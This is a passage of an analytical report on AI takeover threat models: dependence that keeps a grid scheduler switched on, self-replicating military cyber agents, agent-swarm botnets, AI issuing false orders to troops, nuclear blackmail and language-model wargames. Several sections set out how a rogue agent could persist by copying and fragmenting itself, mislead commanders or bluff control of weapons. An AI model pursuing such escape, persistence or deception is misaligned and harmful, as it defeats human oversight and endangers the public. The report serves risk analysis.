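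One of their cases concerns people who know they should switch an AI off and don't, because they depend on it. The case is general, but it fits the invented grid scheduler from the start of the report, the AI that decides which power stations run each hour:

1. The loss to avoid is a long regional blackout. The hazard is a grid with too little spare capacity, because the scheduler has been cutting reserves to save money.
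2. The utility's managers and dispatchers are the controller, and the grid with the scheduler inside it is the process. Their command is to turn the scheduler off and plan by hand. The information they get back is the reserve figure on their screens.
3. The figure falls below the safe limit. The command is now necessary, and they do not give it.
4. The reason is that the people who used to plan by hand have retired. Turning the scheduler off would risk a blackout this week, while leaving it on risks a worse one at some unknown date. The managers wait, and by next year they depend on it even more.

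This sequence can happen without hacking, deception or any motive on the AI's part. The managers want to remove the scheduler and could do so in a minute, yet it stays in control. It's debatable whether that is a seizure, but the scheduler's control would last longer than any of the attacks in the table.

In another of their cases, the AI acts faster than people can follow. If the scheduler revised its orders every few seconds and the dispatchers took ten minutes to understand each change, a stop order would usually come too late. The dispatchers would have to predict the AI's behaviour instead of reacting to it, and Barrett and colleagues expect such predictions to be poor.

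This kind of analysis can show how control might fail but not how often it will. The paper demonstrates its framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chat messages, and it does not claim that its list of causes is complete. There is also no public example of a utility that wants to remove a general-purpose AI and can't. The case for worrying about delegated control is that it needs no new technical ability, only more of the adoption already happening.

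### Military agents that copy themselves

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that the most dangerous intruder may be an AI agent that a government builds to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. States would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because a threat to civilian life gives them leverage. A smaller state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Competition would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly, and one might escape control.

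The second half of the argument is that a rogue program would be hard to remove. It would not run out of fuel and ammunition, as a rogue armed drone soon does. It could copy itself to computers in many countries. It could also divide one model among many machines and keep spare pieces elsewhere, so that the network would repair itself when defenders removed a part. To remove the program completely, defenders would have to find every fragment, and they could never be certain that they had.

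Dubber and Lazar argue that AI agents may not be too brittle to work alone in computer networks, which are easier to interpret than a battlefield because traffic follows fixed formats. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Dubber and Lazar also argue that large models could be hidden despite their size, since thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being promptly detected. They doubt that a ban would work, because states could not verify it and software spreads easily.

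Events since then have strengthened their claim about feasibility. In 2025 they considered independent decision-making in the last stage of an attack the weakest link, and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. A year later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their own targets and worked on them for days.

The claim about containment is sound if containment means deleting every copy of the agent, but weaker if it means keeping the agent out of a power station. A utility can cut its own connections without finding a single copy, and Dubber and Lazar rely on this when they recommend separated networks and manual overrides. They also acknowledge that dividing a model among distant machines would make it slow. If 20 machines have to work in sequence, with a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, every fragment of a word takes at least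 a second, and a plan of 1,000 fragments takes about 17 minutes. That is fast enough to prepare an attack over several weeks but far too slow to balance a grid.

An agent like this would therefore be much better at repeatedly disrupting infrastructure than at running it. Disruption could still give it power over people. If it could black out a region whenever it chose, it could make demands without having to run the grid.

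### A swarm that takes over the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that argues for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months (by some point between March and September 2027), a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to hijack "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers that follow one operator's commands. He worries that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he does not predict that a swarm will carry out such an attack.

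His assumption that skill may grow without better behaviour has some support. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with its protective filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the two models that solved Zero Energy.

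Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found security specialists divided. Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap to maintain once its operator has hijacked the devices, but AI agents need a model and computing power. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and anyone who uses a freely available one still has to pay for computing.

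Money may be less of a limit than Lee suggests. The quickest Zero Energy run cost $50, and at that price an attack on a million networks would cost $50 million. If each network took as long as that run, about 7,400 agents working nonstop could finish in a month, and OpenAI launched more agents than that in July. This estimate favors the attacker, since real networks have defenders and the first victims would warn the rest. Control of the hardware is a more serious obstacle. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off. To keep running, a swarm would need thousands of powerful chips whose owners did not notice it or could not stop it.

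Others told Sabin that a swarm would not have to capture everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said a swarm could have worldwide effects by compromising a few widely used software suppliers, and that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. The 2008 worm Conficker gives some support to both sides. It infected millions of computers and survived on some for years despite an international effort to remove it. But millions is a small fraction of the billions of devices online, and the internet kept working.

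Defenders will have AI too. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, counts other, equally powerful AI systems among the tools people could use to fight back. These systems could certainly help find and repair weaknesses. They would help less in power and water because, as Sabin notes, many operators lack staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service.

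A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 therefore seems unlikely, even if a swarm with the wrong aims appears. A swarm that persists on millions of machines and does tens of billions of dollars of damage is much more plausible. It would be a disaster for communications and finance, and it could cut utilities off from sites they supervise remotely. But hijacked office computers and home routers do not control breakers and pumps. The swarm would still have to break into each utility's operational technology to control that equipment, and keep it working after staff noticed.

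## Could an AI take control of armed forces?

An AI almost certainly could not take over a major army today, because people crew, guard or launch nearly all of its weapons. But armed forces already use AI to choose targets, and the Pentagon has reportedly struggled to remove one company's model from its systems. Researchers disagree about whether armies will ever hand over enough fighting and command to AI to make a takeover possible and, if so, how soon.

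### What AI does in armed forces now

The Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir, helps military staff find and rank targets. It has relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects such as vehicles in images, and it recently added general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000.

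The United States relied on Maven in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. At 1,000 targets a day, a new one arrives every 86 seconds, so seven people working at any one time could give each target ten minutes. At 5,000 a day, it would take 35 people. An army that wants careful review can therefore staff it. The greater danger at this speed, as in a grid control room, is that reviewers stop checking advice that is usually right.

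General-purpose models have also spread through ordinary staff work. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI. The platform reached 1.7 million active users in about six months, and those users built 100,000 custom agents on it. There is no public evidence that any of these agents commands weapons.

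Most drones still need a pilot. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned vehicles a year, and Steckler found that all of them require at least one human operator, sometimes a whole crew. Many now carry a little AI. For example, a guidance module costing about $300 lets a Ukrainian drone continue towards a target its pilot has chosen, even if jamming cuts the pilot's connection to the drone. AI assistance of this kind has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The technology that lets groups of drones coordinate among themselves is still immature, and these groups also fly under a pilot's control.

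Some warships and air-defence batteries are the clearest example of weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. Since at least the 1980s, they have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explained in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a person switches the automatic mode on, and the machine then detects and engages threats by itself. Forces have seldom used these modes in combat, and Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003.

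So the military systems that can act alone are narrow and cannot plan a takeover. General-purpose systems have more of the breadth that planning one would require, but they mostly advise and do not yet control weapons. Power and water companies divide work between the two kinds of system in much the same way.

### The Minab strike and the limits of review

During the Iran campaign, an American airstrike hit a school in the town of Minab. Steckler says the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* puts the number of children killed at about 120. Newsweek also reported in November 2026 that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,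 according to Outlook India. Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say how much AI contributed. Over-reliance is a plausible explanation because people tend to defer to a machine's advice, a well-documented tendency called automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry warn that general-purpose models encourage it by producing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. If the file behind a recommendation is years out of date, a reviewer who checks the recommendation only against that file will find nothing wrong.

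Even if AI turns out to have been the main cause, the Minab strike was closer to a pilot trusting a faulty instrument than to an AI seizing control. People chose to use the system and could have cancelled the strike, and no AI kept control of a weapon when they wanted it back.

The same weakness could still matter in a seizure, since an AI that wanted to move armed forces might only have to feed them a convincing false report. Something like this has happened by accident. *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a September 2026 CNN story about an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air preparing to act against the ship when human intelligence caught the error. An AI doing this deliberately would also have to corrupt independent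 sources such as human intelligence, or choose a lie that nobody could check in time.

The Pentagon's reported trouble removing Claude is more relevant to whether an AI could keep control. In February 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not loosen its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited press reports from March that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems.

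This is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical grid scheduler that its managers want to switch off but can't do without. The military came to rely on Claude within a few years, though as far as anyone knows, Claude did nothing to keep its place. The military has since turned more to OpenAI's models, so it may end its dependence on one supplier without becoming less dependent on AI.

### Procurement and secrecy

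Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argued in August 2026, on the online forum LessWrong, that ordinary military procurement will give AI the tools for a takeover, and that secrecy will hide the warning signs. In their view, armies would give an AI control of weapons for their own reasons, so it would not have to steal them.

Recent American policy gives some support to the procurement half of the argument. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June required AI to be reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it made no office responsible for ensuring this and provided no money for the work. The Pentagon had already decided in 2025 to cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. A misaligned model could easily get through this process. So far, though,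 the Pentagon has used these models mostly for planning and paperwork, and a takeover would require them to gain access to weapons or the chain of command.

The argument about secrecy is harder to test because much of the evidence is secret. It gets some support from the fact that Amodei did not know whether his own company's model had been involved at Minab. If the developer cannot find out what its model did on a classified network, outside researchers have very little chance. Even the investigators whom OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack were left with large gaps in what they knew.

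On the other hand, the school strike and the false report about the Chinese ship both reached the press within months, and events that nearly start wars tend to leak. Quieter misbehaviour, like the cases METR found inside AI companies, would be much less likely to leak, though it would probably be the more useful warning. Investigators with security clearances could still look for it, but only if armed forces keep the records and employ people who can interpret them.

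### Steckler's reply

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he takes the recent hacking incidents seriously but doubts that they are precursors to the overthrow of governments by force. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI might want hard power, and asks how it could get it.

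He sees three ways an AI could do this, and it might combine them. It could take control of the existing arsenal, most likely through drones and other systems that an army had built and handed over to AI. It could build its own arsenal, using automated factories or people it had persuaded to help. Or it could get armed forces not to fight. It might do this by threatening, extorting or coaxing their leaders into ordering them to stand down, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, that nobody dared resist.

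Steckler's case against the first of these begins with the size of the American military. It has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is under guard, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says that a swarm of agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

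Before an AI could take over such a force, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with machines that do not yet exist. Steckler expects this to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. Meanwhile, people would be learning more about the dangers of AI. He accepts that a superintelligent system might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks the worst scenarios are improbable because it would have to overcome all of them.

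He also objects for a practical reason. Badly controlled AI in armed forces could do great harm without a takeover, and military officials are more likely to act on that danger than on a scenario they find far-fetched. Many of the same precautions would help with both.

### Does the evidence on adoption support him?

The Carnegie study supports in detail the claim that change will be slow, but it isn't an independent check, because Steckler wrote it. He drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian soldiers, engineers and academics. He identified eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his main example, and considered how a total war with an equal opponent would affect each.

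| Barrier | American example | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | The best object-recognition models do about 30% worse on portable hardware than in the laboratory | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army paired helicopters with an unsuitable drone from 2014 to 2025 | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
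| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Opposition mostly disappears |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Higher output, but still a shortage of key parts |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and was cleared for operations in 2019 | Faster testing to a minimum standard |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off an AI update during fighting near Yemen | Still difficult, however urgent the need |
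| Human oversight | Aircrews in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some faster approvals, with commanders still in charge |

Other writers report similar delays. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) finds little sign of a revolution in office automation at the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and said nothing about their status. That silence also lends some support to the argument about secrecy, since outsiders cannot tell whether the projects failed, ran late or went ahead in secret.

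But the rate of change depends heavily on what is changing. Steckler says the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, while CNAS reports that the Pentagon launched its generative AI platform 54 days after the order for it. This is compatible with Canter's observation, because giving a million people a chatbot is far easier than reorganising their work around it. Still, Maven shows that software can change how a campaign runs within a few years, even when the aircraft and crews stay the same.

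This exposes a weakness in Steckler's argument. Guards, crews and the lack of an internet connection protect equipment, but an army also depends on orders, intelligence and supplies, and much of this already relies on computers. Even if a helicopter has no internet connection, its crew still takes off when ordered to. An AI that wrote the plans and transmitted the orders could direct manned equipment without hacking it, as long as the crews believed the orders came from their commanders.

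It is unclear how long an AI could control armed forces by giving orders to people. Crews talk to one another, officers can phone to check an order, and soldiers may refuse one that is plainly unlawful. An order to attack their own government would face all of these checks at once. The AI would probably do better with orders that looked routine, such as sending a unit to the wrong place or keeping it on its base. Such orders could paralyse an army for a time, which might be enough to help an accomplice in a coup, but lasting command would be much harder to achieve.

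### Could competition force armies to hand over control?

Most of Steckler's critics accept that armed forces change slowly in peacetime, but argue that rivalry or war would compel them to change faster. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, writes that once an opponent automates its forces, a military may have to do the same. AI systems don't tire, and a force made up of them could act with extraordinary speed and coherence.

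Torges's main concern is that replacing people with perfectly obedient machines removes a protection against illegal or corrupted orders, which in a human army have to pass through many people who can question, delay or refuse them. The danger therefore depends on how few people or AI systems control a decisive share of the force. In a hypothetical force of 10,000 armed drones, 10,000 people have to go along with a takeover if each drone has its own pilot, and 2,000 if each pilot directs five drones. If AI systems each direct 100 drones, an intruder has to capture only 100 systems. If a single AI directs all of those systems, an intruder has to capture only that AI, and a misaligned AI in that position would already control the whole force.

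This is a good answer to Steckler's figures, because an AI would not need 2 million troops or 750 bases if a much smaller automated force could defeat them. The argument fails if automated weapons remain a supplement to manned ones, because the manned forces could then fight back.

Commanders also have strong reasons to avoid such an arrangement. Torges expects them to want safeguards that authenticate orders and limit how much of the force any one system can reach, because these safeguards protect the commanders' own control. Authentication would do little against a misaligned AI that already had the authority to give orders. Limiting the AI's reach would help more, but it would also reduce the coordination that made automation attractive.

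Scharre told Rodriguez that combat could become too fast for people to take part in decisions. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines make bad decisions, but make them faster. Scharre compares this kind of combat with stock trading, where programs act in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. He fears "flash wars" that escalate before people can intervene, because nobody can halt a war the way exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently.

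In a war fought at that speed, people would lose control even if no AI had seized it. Two fleets of drones could destroy each other, and much else, while following their programming exactly. But the speed would also help an AI that did try to keep command, because a commander who switched it off during the fighting might lose the battle.

Scharre is closer to Steckler on timing. He expects the shift to take decades and notes that armed forces tend to be conservative. He also thinks keeping people in control is probably valuable, even if machines become better at many of the tasks. He gave the interview before the Iran war, in which AI-assisted targeting spread faster than his timetable might suggest, although people still approved the strikes.

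Ukraine provides the best real test of the argument from competition. It has been fighting for survival since 2022, against an opponent whose jamming gives autonomous systems an advantage. Approving a new unmanned system there used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. Yet Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, because people outperformed the autonomous systems available. This is strong evidence against the idea that war alone makes armies hand over control. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with systems that flew better than people, which is the case the critics have in mind.

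Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or absent. This supports Steckler's case, because a distant AI could not easily seize weapons it cannot reach. But a drone that loses contact with its pilot must operate autonomously or fail, so poor connectivity adds to the pressure on armies to put more autonomy on board, while also making the drone harder to recall.

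### Rival armies and smaller wars

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, doubts that other countries' forces would be much protection against an AI that had taken over one army. She expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI to defend against other AI-run militaries. Developers are likely to train these systems in similar ways, so the systems might share the same faults. If the systems running the American and Chinese forces were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if they had different aims.

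The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in large numbers, but nearly all ran on a single model and could message each other freely. Systems in opposing armies would have to bargain across two closed networks, or correctly guess each other's actions, while each side's operators watched for signs of enemy influence. Cotra's scenario also depends on complete reliance on AI, which Steckler doubts. If he is right about the next decade, a rogue group of agents that formed in 2027 would have to stay hidden for years before there was an automated army to take over.

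Cotra adds that the situation would be precarious even with well-aligned AI. A company that used AI to speed up its own research might pull far ahead of its competitors and gain power that governments could not match. When she wrote the essay in June 2026, the leading companies were within a few months of one another, which limited what any of them could do alone.

Steckler's figures are for the richest military in the world, and smaller forces may face fewer of the obstacles he lists. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that a fragile state worn down by a long war might use AI for intelligence, coordination and decision-making in place of the officials and officers it lacks. The paper describes this as plausible but dependent on circumstances, and notes that the effect could reverse if AI supported human decisions instead of replacing them. Mixing human and AI forces would also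 make it harder to identify which system caused a failure, and to intervene.

This assumes that such forces can get highly capable AI. Some already have access to useful models. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that a group in northern Yemen used Claude in three missile and rocket programmes. The group used Claude in place of software engineers and did not put it in command of anything. An AI that gained control of a small army would still be far from controlling a large one, but it could do terrible damage locally and might draw larger powers into the war.

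### The facts that would decide the dispute

Steckler and his critics disagree more about future armed forces than about today's, and several measurements would show who is right.

Whether an AI could take control of armed forces depends most on how much of their combat power can move and fire without a crew, pilot or launch team. That share is now small. If Ukraine began training fewer pilots while launching more drones, that would be an early sign that machines had become good enough to replace pilots. A few automated squadrons would matter much less than an automated force able to defeat the manned units around it.

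The number of separate systems that hold that power also matters. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon went from one to eight companies authorised to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks in May 2026. Having more suppliers offers some protection against a fault in one model, if the other models do not share the fault and armed forces spread important work among them. Putting the same model in charge of intelligence, planning and weapons would remove most of that protection.

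A third question is whether forces can still fight after they turn the AI off. An army could find out by running a major exercise without it and measuring how much slower and less accurate its staff became. The difficulty of removing Claude suggests that some headquarters may already struggle to work without AI, though a helicopter company that can fly and shoot without it would have much less trouble.

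The last is whether a person reads and approves an order before soldiers or machines carry it out, and whether that person has enough time and independent information to reject it. Commanders have time for this when they choose targets hours ahead. If waiting ten minutes for approval regularly loses battles, they will be under heavy pressure to stop waiting. Crews might then receive orders that no officer had read, and an AI could direct the equipment despite the guards and locked hangars in Steckler's account.

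## Could an AI start or threaten a nuclear war?

An AI could help start a nuclear war by giving false or hurried advice to the people who control the weapons. It is much less likely to launch missiles itself. As far as outsiders can tell, every nuclear-armed state still relies on people to order a launch, and seven of the nine have promised in some form to keep doing so.

### From warning to launch

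Nuclear command, control and communications is the part of command and control that handles nuclear weapons. Its structure is opaque and varies between countries, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Every country's system must warn leaders of an attack in time and let them carry out their nuclear plans.

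In the American system, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. Officers judge whether the alarm is real and brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president picks from prepared options and proves their identity with a code. Crews in submarines and missile bunkers check the order against codes they already hold, and at least two people must act together to launch. A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so after detection and briefing the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

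Older AI systems, which follow rules that people wrote, already assist with parts of this work, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024). Su and colleagues find that discussion of newer systems centres on warning, targeting, and giving leaders analysis and options. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of United States Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission. There is no public evidence that any state has connected a general-purpose model to launch authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for lower-risk uses, such as planning and predicting which equipment will need maintenance, under limits that states set for themselves.

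### Always, never and the alarm of 1983

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never work otherwise. Paul Scharre calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet. An extra lock keeps out a thief but might also delay a valid order. A machine that retaliated automatically would work even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders, but it might also retaliate against an attack that never happened. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s. By most accounts it instead settled on a system called Perimeter, which left the last step in a launch to a few officers in a bunker.

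In September 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had a "funny feeling" about the alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and correctly reported a malfunction. Rodriguez says that passing on the warning would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. That is probably too strong, because the decision to launch belonged to Petrov's superiors, though they would have had only minutes to make it.

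Unlike Oko, Petrov understood what an attack would be for, and he was willing to doubt the machine. Doubt is valuable here because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. Even if engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, 10 out of 11 alarms would still be false.

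A modern AI might well reach Petrov's conclusion, partly because his story is in its training data. It is harder to know how an AI would treat a false alarm unlike any before. Scharre points out that developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no real surprise attacks to train or test a warning system on.

### Launch without a human decision

An AI could launch a nuclear weapon if a government gave it the authority, most plausibly because the government feared that an enemy's first strike would kill everyone able to order a launch. An AI without that authority would have to get into isolated networks, produce a valid order and get it carried out by crews trained to reject invalid ones. That would be far harder than the break-ins at Hugging Face or in the British test ranges.

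Codes, crews and the rule that two people must act together help guard against intruders. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, also wants states to keep any AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. He proposes automatic "firebreaks" to block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. None of these safeguards would stop a government that chose to automate retaliation, because it could remove them.

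### Bad advice and too little time

An AI could help start a nuclear war by misleading leaders, even if launch codes and crews stayed in place. It might report an attack that is not happening, or combine scattered data in a way that makes a threat look more certain than it is. Kimball worries that leaders with minutes to act could receive a list of strike options written by software, and that automation bias would lead them to trust it. The false report about a Chinese ship that sent American aircraft into the air shows how such an error could begin.

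Bad data can have the same effect as a bad model. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built an intelligence system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre says the KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they supplied bogus ones.

Conventional forces could also draw a state into nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons might strike sites linked to an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. It says India attacked such sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case does not show that these strikes lead to nuclear war.

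Requiring a human decision does little against this danger, because the AI has misled the person deciding. Independent evidence helps more. If satellites and radars feed separate software, one faulty model cannot make both report the same imaginary missiles. Giving leaders more time to decide also helps, which is why Kimball wants states to abandon plans that depend on retaliating before enemy missiles land. He would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Su and colleagues note, however, that AI could detect an attack sooner and give leaders longer to think. The effect on the risk of war depends on whether leaders spend the extra minutes checking the alarm.

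### Nuclear blackmail

An AI might threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who tried to take back what it had seized. Steckler lists this as one way an AI could get armed forces not to fight. It is the most speculative of the three dangers, and the only one in which nuclear weapons would help an AI hold on to power.

An AI's nuclear threat would work only if people believed that the AI could launch and that it would. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. An AI might therefore convince others more easily than a person could that it would carry out its threat. But a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and data centres the AI runs on, which would make its threat less believable.

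The AI might also be bluffing about controlling the weapons. The best protection is a quick way to check. If crews can report over a channel the AI does not control, and can disable their weapons by hand, leaders may be able to call the bluff. If leaders cannot reach their crews, they might have to treat a false claim as true.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried to learn how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), put five models of the time in charge of invented countries. Most escalated, some started arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons, often suddenly and without a clear pattern.

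Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action that did not have to match. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

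At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one of them, and simulated accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, which is mildly reassuring about nuclear blackmail, although people might give in where the models did not.

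A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22% of those answers, depending on the model.

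Part of the gap between the studies arises because each game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games. Each side could respond to the other's escalation, one side had to win, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again.

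The main reason not to base policy on these games is that they are artificial. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately so, with fictional states and set conditions for victory, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His 95% figure comes from 21 games of one design, in which a nuclear attack had no real consequences for the models. Jensen and colleagues used one-off multiple-choice questions, so the models could not negotiate or ask for more information. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither can show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. A model working inside a military headquarters would also have different instructions, documents and tools.

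The studies are more useful as a warning about taking advice from models. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. The inconsistency between identical runs is harder to excuse, because a leader who asks once can't know whether the model would give the same advice again.

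### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements on the issue from seven nuclear-armed states. A human "in the loop" must select and authorise a target before a weapon can engage it, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the weapon.

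In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). But RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Recent statement on human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
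|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use (2022) | Against |
| France | Same wording as the United Kingdom (2022) | Against |
| China | Relevant weapons stay under human control, and people take ultimate responsibility (2025) | Abstained |
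| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on use and urges other nuclear states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | No known commitment | Against |
| North Korea | No known commitment | Against |

A state could vote against the resolution and still support human control. The resolution, which is not legally binding, covers the whole command system as well as the decision to launch, and urges states to publish policies for putting human control into practice. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the United States rejecting "centralized control over a critical technology", but that explanation concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general.

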